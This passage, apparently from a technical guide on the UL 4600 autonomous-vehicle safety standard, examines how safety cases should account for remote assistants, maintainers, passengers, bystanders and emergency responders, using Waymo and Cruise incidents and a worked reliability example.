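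| Decider | Answers a specific question, or approves a plan, when the system asks | Saying whether a light is red or green |
| Responder | Deals with an open-ended problem that the automation can't handle | Planning how a stuck car can get out |
| Standby | Stays alert and available to take on another role | Waiting in an operations centre |
| Maintainer | Keeps the vehicle fit to operate | Judging whether a car with a warning light should end its trip |

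A supervisor has to notice the problem. A decider relies on the system to detect it and then answers a specific question, while a responder gets a more open-ended request for what to do next. Most of what the industry calls remote assistance is deciding or responding.

He replies to the industry that the system wouldn't ask for a person's opinion if it were sure enough to act without one. The answer therefore affects what the vehicle does, since asking would otherwise be a waste of time, and the person has a responsibility to answer carefully. He also rejects the defence that the system asks only out of caution, because an answer that changes the vehicle's behaviour contributes to whatever follows.

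Koopman accepts that identifying an object or the state of a traffic signal isn't the whole driving task, but says it is part of it. *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* lists other judgements that remote staff may make: what a police officer's hand signal means, when to take a turn at a one-lane bridge, whether a shape is a person or an optical effect, and whether a car may move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian. To Koopman, it matters whether the operator's decision can harm somebody, not whether there is a remote steering wheel.

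A remote assistant's mistakes can cause harm even under a narrow definition of driving, because some dangerous work, such as checking for a person trapped under a car, falls outside the driving task. The vehicle must also detect when it needs help. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Cruise's remote staff intervened only at a car's request, and in the 2023 crash the car dragged a trapped pedestrian without waiting for an answer to its alert.

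Finally, Koopman objects to the claim that the computer is responsible. He calls this "accountability laundering" because a computer isn't a legal person and owes nobody a duty of care. He warns that it lets companies hire the cheapest remote staff they can find. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. The company says that all its assistants hold driving licences and undergo background checks and drug tests. It also tests them for colour blindness.

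Koopman prefers that either the computer or a qualified human driver be fully in charge at any moment. If the computer accepts bad advice from an assistant, he considers the computer at fault and thinks its manufacturer should be held responsible. He recommends against blaming the assistant, who could become the scapegoat for a badly designed system.

Much of this concerns accountability, which UL leaves out of scope as a legal matter. Showing that assistants affect safety doesn't settle which reading is right, since maintainers affect safety too and a safety case may count what they do. Koopman's narrower point, that recognising lights and objects is part of driving, is the one that supports the driving reading. It is a strong point, because a developer that uses a camera to read traffic lights would certainly call that part of the driving task, and the work doesn't seem to change when a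 person in an office does it. Koopman helped write UL 4600, but he doesn't interpret the standard in these articles.

### The red light in San Francisco, January 2024

A driverless Waymo car started forward from a stop at a San Francisco junction against a red light. It detected a crossing moped and braked. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car. The two vehicles didn't touch, and nobody reported an injury. These details come from Waymo's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024) reproduces.

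Waymo doesn't mention remote staff in its account there. Koopman, citing a Forbes article, attributes the car's move to an incorrect command from a remote operator. He infers that Waymo's assistants help decide what colour a light is, but the exact question and answer are not public.

If the wrong command is treated as advice, it was a failure inside the item, and the developer would have to identify it as a hazard and argue that it happens rarely enough or does little enough harm. The car's braking gives some support to the claim that the onboard system kept the driving task, because it avoided a collision that the command had made possible. But the rider still fell, so a claim that the vehicle "avoids collisions after a wrong answer" would have been true in this case but would not have covered the harm. The claim needs to cover what other road users do when the vehicle moves off wrongly.

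If an assistant who reads a traffic light for the car is driving, the developer could not take credit in the safety case for the times when assistants read lights correctly. The developer would have to show that the car reads them well enough alone or waits when it can't. The car's response to the command would be in scope under both interpretations. If its designers claim that it rejects unsafe advice, a car that enters a junction on red because someone told it to has an onboard defect.

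### The school bus in Austin, 12 January 2026

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has published much more detail about this incident, which it is investigating under the number HWY26FH007. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a school bus that stopped in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

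An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, so six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

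The account is preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Still, the sequence casts doubt on the claim that assistants only advise. The car had already responded correctly, but it moved after the assistant's wrong answer, and if it could have rejected that answer, it did not. Koopman makes this point in his slides about the incident, and it is hard to dispute.

The system may have had little information it could use to reject the answer. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors, as in Waymo's video of the cyclist. But when an assistant is asked what colour a light is or whether a bus's signals are active, the answer supplies the fact that the system couldn't determine confidently. Evidence that a car can reject unsafe paths therefore shouldn't count as evidence that it can reject wrong answers to these questions.

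The question put to the assistant also combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so "No" could mean either that it isn't a bus or that the signals are off. Nobody has shown that this confused the assistant. But *When Stopping Fails* argues that developers must formalise remote guidance so that a vehicle can interpret it without ambiguity, and the questions should be written with the same care. On the advice reading, the wording is part of the item, and the developer must ensure that the screen and its questions are suitable and effective. On the driving reading, the assistant's screen resembles a teleoperator's console, whose design UL leaves out of scope.

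Under the driving reading, the developer gets no credit for the assistant's good answers, which is cautious. But the danger of bad answers may also fall out of scope, because UL excludes risk that operators introduce by driving. An assessor could then decline to examine the assistant in Austin at all. Under the advice reading, the assistant's mistakes belong in the safety case as human contributions to risk.

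A software fault, as well as assistants' answers, led Waymo cars to pass school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release in August 2025. Cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software determined that they were in the bus's way. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, and of no collisions. It had installed a fix in all affected cars by 17 November, eight weeks before the Austin incident, but the fix would not have corrected the assistant's "No". A safety case for stopping at school buses therefore needs at least two branches, one for the software's decision to move and another for the assistants' answers that can release the vehicle.

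Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported on 9 November that NHTSA had opened a recall query, a further stage of investigation, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles.

### Writing the argument on the advice reading

Suppose that the small delivery vehicle's safety case claims that it doesn't pass a school bus that is loading or unloading children. On the advice reading, the developer could support this with five claims:

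1. The vehicle detects stopped vehicles that may be school buses, and stops for them.
2. If its software can't tell whether a bus's signals are active, it stays stopped and sends the assistant clear images and an unambiguous question.
3. Assistants answer the question correctly often enough.
4. The vehicle interprets the answer as its designers intended, and refuses to move if its sensors contradict the answer.
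5. The vehicle stays acceptably safe if the answer is late or wrong, or never comes.

Only claim 3 relies on a person for safety. For its evidence, the developer can consult AVSC (2026), a best practice the consortium published in August on training, qualifying and assessing remote assistants. The 2023 document alone wouldn't be enough, because it mainly describes what the assistants do and only makes suggestions about training. An audit against the 2023 document, such as Waymo's, is evidence that a company follows the practice, but it doesn't show how often the assistants' answers are right.

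Claims 3 and 5 depend on each other. If the vehicle were safe after any wrong answer, claim 3 would be unnecessary. If the vehicle can catch only some wrong answers, claim 3 must cover the rest, and the developer should list them. In Austin, that list would have included a wrong "No" about a bus that the car couldn't classify by itself.

The developer should also state that the argument relies on the advice reading, and explain why the assistants' work isn't part of the driving task. Otherwise an assessor who prefers the driving reading may reject claim 3, and therefore the main claim.

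### Writing the argument on the driving reading

Here the developer removes claim 3 and changes claim 2. The vehicle stays stopped until its own sensors show that the bus has switched off its lights and retracted its stop arms, or has gone. An assistant may tell the vehicle to wait longer, and may also talk to the bus driver or arrange for somebody to collect the vehicle. The assistant's answer can't make the vehicle move when the vehicle's own evidence is insufficient.

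Waiting is a minor problem at a school bus, which usually leaves soon, but at a broken traffic light the vehicle might wait for hours and block the junction. The developer could then improve the vehicle until it can cross by itself, or exclude broken lights from the ODD and justify the exclusion. It could also treat a crossing with an assistant's help as remote driving and argue for it separately, outside the UL 4600 assessment. UL's scope text suggests that it expects developers to face such situations, because one of its examples is a fire scene with a crowd in the street, hoses on the ground and traffic signals out. If a safety case covered that scene only by having the vehicle ask an assistant, it would rely on the assistant completely.

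Evidence gathered with remote assistants needs the same care as evidence gathered with supervisors. Waymo told Markey that over 127 million miles its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. Its assistants were answering questions while the cars operated, so the figure includes any benefit from their correct answers and any harm from their wrong ones. It may be good evidence that the whole service is safe, but a developer who uses a figure like this to show that the vehicle is safe without human judgement would take credit for assistants without saying so.

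The driving reading is the better default for questions about the state of the road, such as the colour of a light or what an object is. An argument that takes no credit for assistants will also satisfy an assessor who accepts the advice reading, provided that it covers the harm assistants' wrong answers could do. An argument that takes credit for them may not satisfy an assessor who accepts the driving reading. The advice reading fits other questions well, because a person who confirms that a car is clean, or tells it that the city will close a road tomorrow, does what a cleaner or dispatcher would do for a human driver.

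### No answer, a late answer or a wrong answer

Both arguments need claim 5, and a developer should write it as three separate claims, because each failure calls for different evidence.

If a request for remote help goes unanswered, the vehicle must already be safe where it is or be able to get somewhere safe. Aurora says its truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's car moves to a safe position or stays in one if the connection fails during a request, and Nuro's comes to "a safe state". A safety case has to define that state. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on vehicle automation, has argued for years that SAE should set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written in response to Waymo cars that appeared to stop in junctions and traffic lanes during a power cut in San Francisco,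 distinguishes a vehicle that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help from one that simply pauses.

SAE's definition of remote assistance makes the problem worse because the vehicle asks for help in a situation it "cannot manage". *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* argues that such a situation may itself carry unreasonable risk. The developer therefore has to show that the vehicle reduces the risk before it asks for help, not only that it stops after the connection fails. Koopman puts reducing the risk first in his list of steps for safe remote assistance.

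A remote assistant's answer can be correct when given but out of date when it reaches the vehicle. For example, "the light is green" becomes dangerous to act on after a few seconds. May Mobility wrote that its system prevents the execution of expired commands, and a developer could claim the same after setting an expiry time for each type of question. An answer about a closed road can stay valid for an hour, much longer than an answer about a school bus's stop arm.

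The developer should deliberately give the vehicle wrong answers, in simulation and on a test track, and record which ones it acts on. If an assistant says that a bus's signals are active when they are off, the vehicle waits unnecessarily, but if the assistant says they are off when they are active, the vehicle may drive past children who are crossing the road. The vehicle can therefore accept "wait" from one person but require further confirmation before it accepts "go", such as a second assistant's agreement or confirmation from its own sensors. Sensor confirmation is the stronger safeguard because it doesn't rely on a person, whereas a second assistant who sees the same poor image may make the same mistake.

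## Arguments that rely on maintainers, inspectors, occupants and bystanders

UL 4600 is much clearer about people who don't drive, because entry f of the in-scope list in UL's third edition names them, including maintainers, occupants and non-road users. The list is open-ended, so a developer should add anyone else who matters, such as a tow-truck driver.

The entry covers harm as well as help. A worker who cleans a lidar sensor may also scratch it, and a developer that counts the cleaning but never mentions the scratching has dealt with half of the entry. Some examples of what a safety case might have to consider:

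| Person | Omission | Mistake | Malicious act | Lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | Skips a sensor check | Fits a sensor at the wrong angle | Loosens a sensor mount | Finds a cracked sensor cover |
| Cargo handler | Leaves off a strap | Loads the weight too far back | Tampers with the load | Refuses an overweight pallet |
| Occupant | Leaves a door ajar | Opens a door in front of a cyclist | Breaks the exit button | Reports smoke |
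| Bystander | Doesn't look before crossing | Misreads the vehicle's signal | Sprays paint on a camera | Closes a door |

UL 4600 leaves the details of information security out of scope, although it requires a security plan and includes some prompt elements specific to autonomous vehicles. It does cover physical damage to a sensor.

### A depot worker's daily sensor check

Suppose that every morning a worker at the small delivery vehicle's depot inspects and cleans each sensor, then parks the vehicle in front of a patterned board to test whether the sensors are calibrated, meaning that they point in the directions recorded in the software.

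The check controls the hazard of the vehicle hitting a pedestrian whom it detected too late or in the wrong place. Dirt on a sensor can delay detection, and poor calibration gives the wrong position. If a camera points two degrees off, a pedestrian 25 metres ahead appears almost 90 centimetres to one side. The software may then register a person standing in the lane as being on the pavement.

The check can fail in several ways, and the vehicle can detect some of them better than others.

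| What goes wrong | Effect | What the vehicle could detect by itself |
|---|---|---|
| The worker skips the check. | A dirty or misaligned sensor may leave the depot. | It has no record of a check that day. |
| The worker smears a lens. | The camera's image is blurred. | The image has lost contrast. |
| Somebody has moved the patterned board. | The test "corrects" a good camera into a bad one. | The camera and the lidar disagree about where objects are. |
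| The worker overlooks a bent roof rack. | Every sensor on the rack points the wrong way. | Probably little, if it only compares those sensors with each other. |

The board matters too, because UL's scope includes defects in tools and support systems.

A lens that is clean when the vehicle leaves the depot may be muddy by noon, with nobody from the depot there to wipe it. In an article on autonomous trucks, UL Standards & Engagement lists a mud-covered sensor among the problems that a safety case should address. Even if the depot does its work well, the delivery vehicle therefore has to detect dirty and misaligned sensors on the road and respond by washing the lens, slowing down or ending the trip.

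Once the vehicle has them, the safety case needs much less from the worker. The developer could write:

1. The vehicle detects dirt and misalignment that would make it miss or misplace a pedestrian, except for the faults named in claim 3.
2. When it detects such a problem, it reduces the risk by itself.
3. The worker finds bent mounts and cracked covers, which the vehicle can't detect reliably.
4. The vehicle doesn't begin its first trip without a record of that day's check.
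5. The risk from a fault that the worker misses stays acceptable until the next check.

Claim 4 covers a skipped check, but not a tired worker who ticks every box without checking properly. The claim is stronger if the calibration equipment creates the record, though no equipment can confirm that somebody looked for cracks.

Claims 1 and 2 can also depend on the worker without the developer noticing. Koopman counts accurate diagnosis among a maintainer's safety responsibilities, because a wrong diagnosis may leave a vehicle operating with a dangerous fault. If the worker can dismiss a sensor warning as a false alarm, the vehicle's fault detection is only as reliable as the worker's judgement. The safety case should specify who may clear a warning and what test the vehicle must pass afterwards.

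The safety argument should also say whose job the check is. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed a contract worker at Waymo's San Francisco depots, who described job levels in which the "L1" job mainly involves managing zones of a parking lot. In a depot like that, "staff check the sensors" is too vague a claim. The developer has to know which level does the check, and whether a contractor could drop the task when it reorganises shifts.

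UL lists inspectors separately from maintainers. An inspector who re-examines some of the vehicles adds a safeguard, but one who only reads the maintenance worker's records will miss a bent roof rack that the worker missed.

### Doors, seat belts and sleeping passengers

Unlike a taxi driver, a Waymo car can't close a door that a passenger has left open. Jacobs reports in *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20* that a car won't move if its sensors detect that a door hasn't fully latched, and that a jammed seat belt can also stop one.

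The claim that a vehicle never drives with a door open therefore does not rely on anyone. But the stopped vehicle may block a lane until someone closes the door. Waymo pays tow-truck drivers $20 or more to close doors through the Honk app. According to The Independent's *Waymo is paying DoorDash drivers to close robotaxi doors*, the company has also tried paying food-delivery drivers. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance* reports that a car may also play a message asking people nearby to close the door.

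A developer shouldn't rely on any of these people to come quickly. One towing operator said it can take ten minutes to an hour just to find the car. It would be safer to argue that the vehicle lets passengers out only where it can stand for an hour at acceptable risk, and to rely on the door closers only to get it back into service. As with requests for remote help, the developer needs to know how often doors are left open. Waymo calls the problem "not too common".

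Waymo's cars may soon have doors that close automatically, in which case the safety argument would no longer rely on a person to close them. Such doors could trap somebody's hand, but UL leaves pinch points to existing standards and practices, so the developer would cite those.

UL 4600 puts the effectiveness of seat belts, airbags and child seats in a crash out of scope, but whether passengers wear their belts is a human contribution. A developer that assumes everybody is belted when estimating injuries from hard braking is relying on that contribution. The vehicle can refuse to start until each occupied seat's belt is fastened, but a passenger may unfasten it later or buckle it behind their back. Because UL 4600's scope includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, the estimate should assume that some passengers are unbelted.

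Sleeping is harder to call misuse, because Reist lists it among the things Waymo invites its passengers to do. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a passenger who fell asleep and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door to ask if he was all right. Any claim that a passenger will answer a question, fasten a belt or get out when told has to allow for passengers who are asleep, and for those who look asleep but are ill.

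### Getting out on demand

The second edition's exit requirement applies directly to occupants. According to UL's list of changes, new text in clause 7.3.1.2 allows "unconditional on demand and safe egress by authorized operator or occupant". *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2 (2022)* (2022) lists safe egress among the subjects for which task groups drafted the changes. The clause number comes from the 2022 edition, so a developer should check it against the 2023 text.

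"Unconditional" and "safe" can conflict when the vehicle is moving. If a passenger asks to get out at 25 miles per hour, unlocking the door at once would be unconditional but not safe. A sensible reading is that the vehicle always accepts the request, stops at the first safe place and lets the passenger out. On that reading, the developer can't make the exit depend on payment, on reaching the destination or on a remote assistant's approval. It is less clear whether the vehicle may drive another mile to get off a bridge, so the developer should settle that question with the assessor early.

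UL's list of changes doesn't define "authorized" either. The word may make the requirement compatible with child locks, which stop some occupants from opening a door. It may also distinguish a passenger who wants to leave from a stranger outside who wants the door open.

The passenger has to decide to leave and make the request. The vehicle has to do the rest, including stopping, staying still and opening even if it has lost power. Being able to exit on request doesn't help a passenger who doesn't ask, such as one who sleeps through a battery fire. For that hazard the developer needs a further claim, for example that an alarm wakes the passenger.

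Passengers may also ask to get out when it isn't safe. If the vehicle has stopped in a live traffic lane, the developer shouldn't count on passengers staying inside until help comes, because some will get out. UL Standards & Engagement noted that the second edition also revised the requirements for approaching and entering the vehicle, so the safety case should cover a person who is still getting in when the vehicle is ready to leave.

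### Assuming that others behave reasonably

Any vehicle driving in a city has to assume something about how other people behave. Suppose the delivery vehicle turns out of a side street. Its developer may assume that approaching cars travel at no more than 10 miles per hour over the limit, and show that the vehicle leaves them enough room to carry on without braking. This assumes ordinary behaviour. If the developer instead argued that approaching drivers will see the vehicle and brake, the safety case would rely on those drivers to prevent a crash that the vehicle would otherwise cause.

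An assessor can tell the two cases apart by asking whether there would be a crash if the other driver carried on. In the first case, there would be no crash.

UL's scope text does not clearly rule out the second argument. Entry f includes other road users and the ways they lower risk, and the examples in exclusion c are all people who look after the vehicle under assessment. On a literal reading, a developer might be able to count another driver's braking as lowering risk.

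An argument that relies on other road users to avoid crashes would be weak, because the developer can't train them or check whether they are looking at their phones. Avoiding a crash can also injure them, as when a moped rider in San Francisco braked for a Waymo car and fell. A developer should treat such reactions as an extra safety margin and leave them out of the argument. It should also measure how often other people have to brake hard or jump aside, because crash records include only the times when they failed to avoid a crash.

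The first argument needs support as well. If drivers on that street usually go 20 miles per hour over the limit, the assumption is false. Pedestrians include small children, people who can't see the vehicle, and people who step out on purpose to test whether it will stop. The vehicle needs its own response to these people, such as slowing down beside parked cars that might hide somebody.

### Emergency responders

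Police officers and firefighters are bystanders who may direct a vehicle or need to take control of it. On 1 March 2026 a Waymo car stopped across a road in Austin and temporarily blocked emergency crews on their way to a mass shooting, according to Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026). A police officer then moved the car.

A safety case should separate the claim that the vehicle keeps out of the way by itself from the claim that a responder can stop or move it if it doesn't. Only the second relies on a person, and the officer in Austin is evidence only for that claim. Moving the car limited the delay, but the officer couldn't help the injured while doing it.

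If responders drive the vehicle away, the standard does not cover how well they drive. As in any handoff, though, the vehicle must release the controls promptly, and it must not start driving itself again while a responder is at the wheel.

In July 2026 NHTSA published a letter to robotaxi operators about such incidents. Stumpf's *'Public Trust Is Earned'* quotes NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, describing "a clear pattern" of vehicles driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to recognise flares or traffic cones. The letter also said that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme edge cases". A developer therefore can't argue that these scenes are rare, as it might for snow. Excluding them from the ODD may not help either, because in UL's example of a fire scene, injured people at the building's exits are calling driverless cars to take them for treatment.

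The third edition added requirements on what happens after an incident, which UL (2023) locates in sections 10.6.6 and 10.6.7. UL Standards & Engagement lists these changes:

- "emergency responder" replaces "first responder" throughout;
- new examples cover other people who may be at the scene;
- new examples show how to put a crashed vehicle into a safe mode if it is in an unsafe position;
- the hazards now include vehicle functions or components that become active or receive power;
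- developers have to consider educational materials and procedures for handling an incident safely.

Firefighters may have to reach under a crashed vehicle to free somebody, and many will never have seen that model. It is therefore better to argue that the vehicle cuts its own drive power after a crash and shows that it has done so than to argue that firefighters know how to disconnect the power first. Training can cover the cases where the vehicle fails to do this. Koopman adds that a crash may damage the vehicle's sensors and controls, so its assessment that it can safely move becomes less reliable when people are closest to it.

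Regulators are beginning to ask for some of this material. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that new state rules will require emergency response plans. A developer can use such a plan to support its argument about what staff and responders will do, but not as evidence that the vehicle can recognise a flare.

### Cargo and roadside inspection

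For trucks, the third edition mainly revised the safety case framework and added examples. One example, in the scope text, is a truck that uses a paved median to get around a blockage and may end up in an oncoming lane. Neither the scope text nor UL's summary of the changes mentions roadside inspection. A developer therefore has to build claims about inspectors from the general rules, as it does for claims about cargo handlers.

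A truck's stopping distance and its risk of rolling over depend on the weight of the load and where it sits. A cargo handler who loads too much, or too high, can therefore invalidate an otherwise correct braking calculation. The truck can check part of this by measuring the weight on each axle before it leaves. As with the sensor check, the safety case then needs to rely on the handler only for what the truck can't measure, such as whether the straps are tight.

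Roadside inspectors can find worn brakes or a loose load, but they see only the trucks they stop, so a developer can't count on them to make up for a missed check at the depot. Inspections may also add a hazard, because an inspector may crawl under the truck. An inspector can ask a driver to turn off the engine or press the brake pedal. A driverless truck has to recognise the order to pull over, stay still while someone is underneath, and apply its brakes on request. Remote assistants such as Bot Auto's, who help to shut a truck down when an officer asks, could assist with this, but the safety case should then cover what happens if the connection fails.

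When several trucks travel as a platoon, one person's mistake can affect more than one of them. UL 4600 lets a developer define the whole platoon as the item, as long as this doesn't make any one vehicle less safe. If the following trucks rely on the first truck's sensors, a missed sensor check on that truck weakens the claims about all of them.

UL Standards & Engagement also describes a proposed federal law, the BUILD America 250 Act, which would require a safety case for automated trucks in interstate commerce. The manufacturer would have to show that the truck is at least as safe as one without an automated driving system. A fair comparison would have to include what truck drivers do besides driving, such as noticing a shifted load, smelling a hot brake, or putting out warning triangles after a breakdown.

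## Evidence for a claim that people will act correctly

Once a developer has identified what a depot worker, a passenger or a remote assistant contributes to safety, it has to show that the person will actually do it. UL leaves the method to the developer. The following five steps aren't part of UL 4600, but they produce an argument that an assessor can check:

1. State the human action as a claim: who does what, on what cue, how quickly and how often.
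2. List the conditions the claim depends on.
3. Attach evidence to each condition.
4. Name the assumptions, which are the conditions that the developer can't prove or control.
5. Set a measurement, with a threshold, that would show the claim failing.

For the remote assistant who tells the small delivery vehicle whether a school bus's signals are on, "Trained staff support the fleet" is a useless claim because no observation could show that it is false. A better claim is "When a stopped vehicle asks whether a school bus's signals are active, an assistant answers correctly within 30 seconds at least 97% of the time." A developer can take credit for this claim only if remote assistance counts as advice, but the same steps still help it find out how answers could do harm if remote assistance counts as driving.

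Steps 2 to 4 might then look like this:

| Condition | Evidence | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant is free. | Records of waiting times; the staffing plan | Vehicles don't all ask at once. |
| The images show the bus's lights and stop arms. | Recordings made by day, at night and in rain | Nothing blocks the view of the bus. |
| The question has only one meaning. | Trials in which assistants explain what they think they are confirming | Nobody rewords the question without repeating the trials. |
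| The assistant knows the law on school buses. | Results of a test on that law | The law stays the same between tests. |
| The assistant is alert. | Error rates for each hour of the shift | Staff who feel unwell report it. |
| The answer is still true when it arrives. | Tests with deliberately delayed answers | The clocks in the vehicle and the office agree. |

Developers are most likely to leave the third column blank. An assumption that is true at launch can become false as the fleet grows, so someone has to be responsible for checking each one.

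### When a licence or a training course counts

Under UL 4600, a safety case can count licences and training only as far as they give objective evidence of ability. An assessor therefore has to check what ability the licensing or training procedure tested, and whether the claim depends on that ability.

A certificate for attending a two-day course shows only that somebody attended. A colour vision test is much better evidence about an assistant who reads traffic lights, though it covers just one of the abilities the job needs. Waymo's certification tests are better evidence still. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, assistants must pass a test for each type of request before they handle live ones, and the software gives them only the tools they are certified to use. The letter omits the pass mark and the number of questions, which an assessor would need to judge how much the tests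 prove.

Driving licences are more controversial. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticises Waymo because its assistants in the Philippines hold Philippine licences instead of American ones. Waymo replies that it trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive. Under UL's rule, the nationality of the licence matters less than what the holder can do. An American licence shows that the holder can drive a car and once passed a test on one state's rules, perhaps twenty years ago. The assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin worked in Michigan and presumably had a licence, since Waymo requires one.

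A missing licence doesn't prove much either. Senator Markey's office found that a few of Motional's assistants had no licence because of a physical disability, which has no bearing on whether they can recognise a flashing red light. A developer would do better to test how assistants respond to school buses and treat the licence as minor supporting evidence.

A person who is able to do a job may still be unfit to do it on a given night. May Mobility asks its assistants before each shift whether they are well rested and sober, and a site manager also assesses them. The questionnaire alone would be weak evidence, because a tired person who needs the money may answer "yes". Aurora (2026) wrote that its remote staff work 12-hour day or night shifts, with breaks away from their desks and a way to report fatigue without punishment. Its safety case would be stronger if Aurora also showed that staff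 answer as accurately in the twelfth hour as in the second.

### Studies that find what can go wrong

The list of conditions in step 2 is only as good as the search behind it. One of the most thorough public searches is Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems*. The researchers, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), modelled an imaginary service with 100 to 300 driverless taxis, an operations centre and a maintenance centre. They combined four methods:

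- **Event sequence diagrams** follow a trip through a series of yes-or-no events to an outcome, such as a completed trip or a risk of collision. The four diagrams contain over 100 events.
- **Concurrent task analysis** breaks each party's goals into tasks and shows where one party's task depends on another's. It produced over 200 tasks.
- **Fault trees** work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. The researchers developed 13 events in this way.
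- **System-theoretic process analysis** looks for unsafe interactions, including those in which no part has broken. An example would be a correct answer that reaches a vehicle after the scene has changed.

One fault tree starts with a remote operator failing to notice that a vehicle needs to stop. Its seven basic causes include a failed self-diagnosis in the vehicle, a lost connection and a status report with too little information for the operator. Only two of the seven are classified as human error, so a developer that tests only its staff, however thoroughly, would have no evidence about the other five.

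Ma and colleagues found 43 hazards and 912 ways in which they could arise. The study is best known for twenty scenarios selected to highlight remote work. In fourteen of them, the operations centre fails to do something, such as contact emergency responders or send the right command. Ten of the twenty received the highest of five risk levels.

A developer can't use these results directly in a UL 4600 safety case, because the hypothetical operators supervise the taxis, and a safety case can't take credit for that supervision. Most of the scenarios about what happens after an incident are easier to use, since calling an ambulance or sending a recovery team involves no driving.

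The study also includes no probabilities. Ma and colleagues rated each hazard by its frequency, its severity and how easily somebody could control it, and deliberately leaned towards overestimating. They then ranked more than sixty measures, such as better training and working conditions, by combining the safety benefit with cost, time and how often the operator must repeat the measure. The ranking helps a manager decide what to do first, but it can't show that the measures are enough.

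They suggest that a fleet operator could define its own, narrower ODD, limited to places with reliable wireless coverage. Fewer vehicles would then lose the connection, and the developer could use a coverage map and connection logs, instead of a general figure from the phone company, to support the claim that a remote operator will answer.

### Estimating and measuring human error

Before launch, a developer may have no record of its staff doing the job, but it can use human reliability analysis to estimate how likely they are to make errors. *Developing safety metrics for human-system interaction in heavy-duty automated vehicles* (Cosmin-Spanoche, 2024) names three such methods, Phoenix, SPAR-H and IDAC, and notes that the nuclear and maritime industries use this kind of assessment. In SPAR-H, which comes from the nuclear industry, an analyst starts with a standard error rate for a type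 of task and adjusts it for factors such as time pressure, fatigue, training and display quality.

Such an estimate is useful for comparing designs, because it shows roughly how much worse people perform when they have ten seconds instead of a minute. But it is weak evidence for a particular error rate, because the basic figures describe people in a control room with written procedures, and looking at a blurred picture of a bus is a rather different job. Cosmin-Spanoche treats applying these methods to automated vehicles as work still to do.

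Trials with the real staff, screens and questions provide better evidence. The developer can replay recorded requests whose correct answers it knows, and measure accuracy and speed. The recordings should include difficult cases, such as a bus in low sun or a picture that arrives late. Mixing a few recordings into ordinary work also helps, because people tend to concentrate harder when they know they are being tested, and an assistant who sees fifty active school buses in an hour will be readier for the next one than an assistant who sees one a month.

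Auditors need independent evidence of the right answer. If they see only the images the assistant saw, they may repeat the assistant's mistake and record it as correct. In Austin the evidence came from video, and the NTSB notes that the school bus carried cameras to catch drivers who pass its stop arms.

Developers can also run trials with passengers and depot workers. To show that an exit button is suitable and effective, a developer could ask people who have never ridden in the vehicle to find the button in the dark. To test the morning sensor inspection, the developer could fit a cracked cover to a vehicle kept at the depot and see whether the worker notices.

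### A worked example: four links in a remote answer

All the figures in this example are illustrative and describe no real fleet. Suppose that the delivery vehicle meets a situation in which it needs a remote answer. Four things have to go right: the vehicle notices the problem (0.99), the connection works (0.995), an answer arrives in time (0.98) and the answer is correct (0.99). If these are independent, the chance that all four go right is

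0.99 × 0.995 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.956

The chain succeeds in about 95.6% of cases, although every link works at least 98% of the time. It fails in about 4,430 of every 100,000 situations.

| Link | Failures per 100,000 | What the vehicle must do |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle doesn't notice the problem. | 1,000 | Stay acceptably safe without having asked for help |
| The connection fails. | 495 | Stay stopped, or get to a safe place |
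| The answer is late. | 1,970 | Stay stopped, or get to a safe place, and discard the late answer |
| The answer is wrong. | 965 | Refuse it if the sensors contradict it |

Each row counts only the cases in which the earlier links worked.

Late answers are the most common failure. Eliminating them would raise the chain's success rate to 97.5%, while a perfect connection would raise it only to 96.0%. Based on these numbers alone, the developer should hire more assistants.

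The vehicle can use its clock to detect a late answer or a dead connection, and it can keep waiting if it has stopped somewhere harmless. It can't detect that it has missed a problem, and it may have no way to detect a wrong answer. These last two kinds of failure make up 1,965 of the 4,430 failures and are more likely to injure somebody. A developer that spent its whole budget on faster answers would greatly improve the percentage but do little to protect children near school buses.

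Remote assistants can't help with problems the vehicle doesn't notice. If it mistakes a school bus for a parked lorry, it drives past without asking for help, however well the assistants are trained. For those cases, the developer needs evidence about the vehicle's perception, just as it would if it had no remote staff.

Training and clearer questions help with the wrong answers. If the vehicle's sensors contradicted 60% of them, about 386 would remain in every 100,000 situations, or roughly one in 260. Some would be harmless, such as telling the vehicle to wait when it could go. For the rest, the developer has to show that the risk is acceptable, or change the vehicle so that it doesn't move off on an assistant's answer alone.

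### How many correct answers are enough

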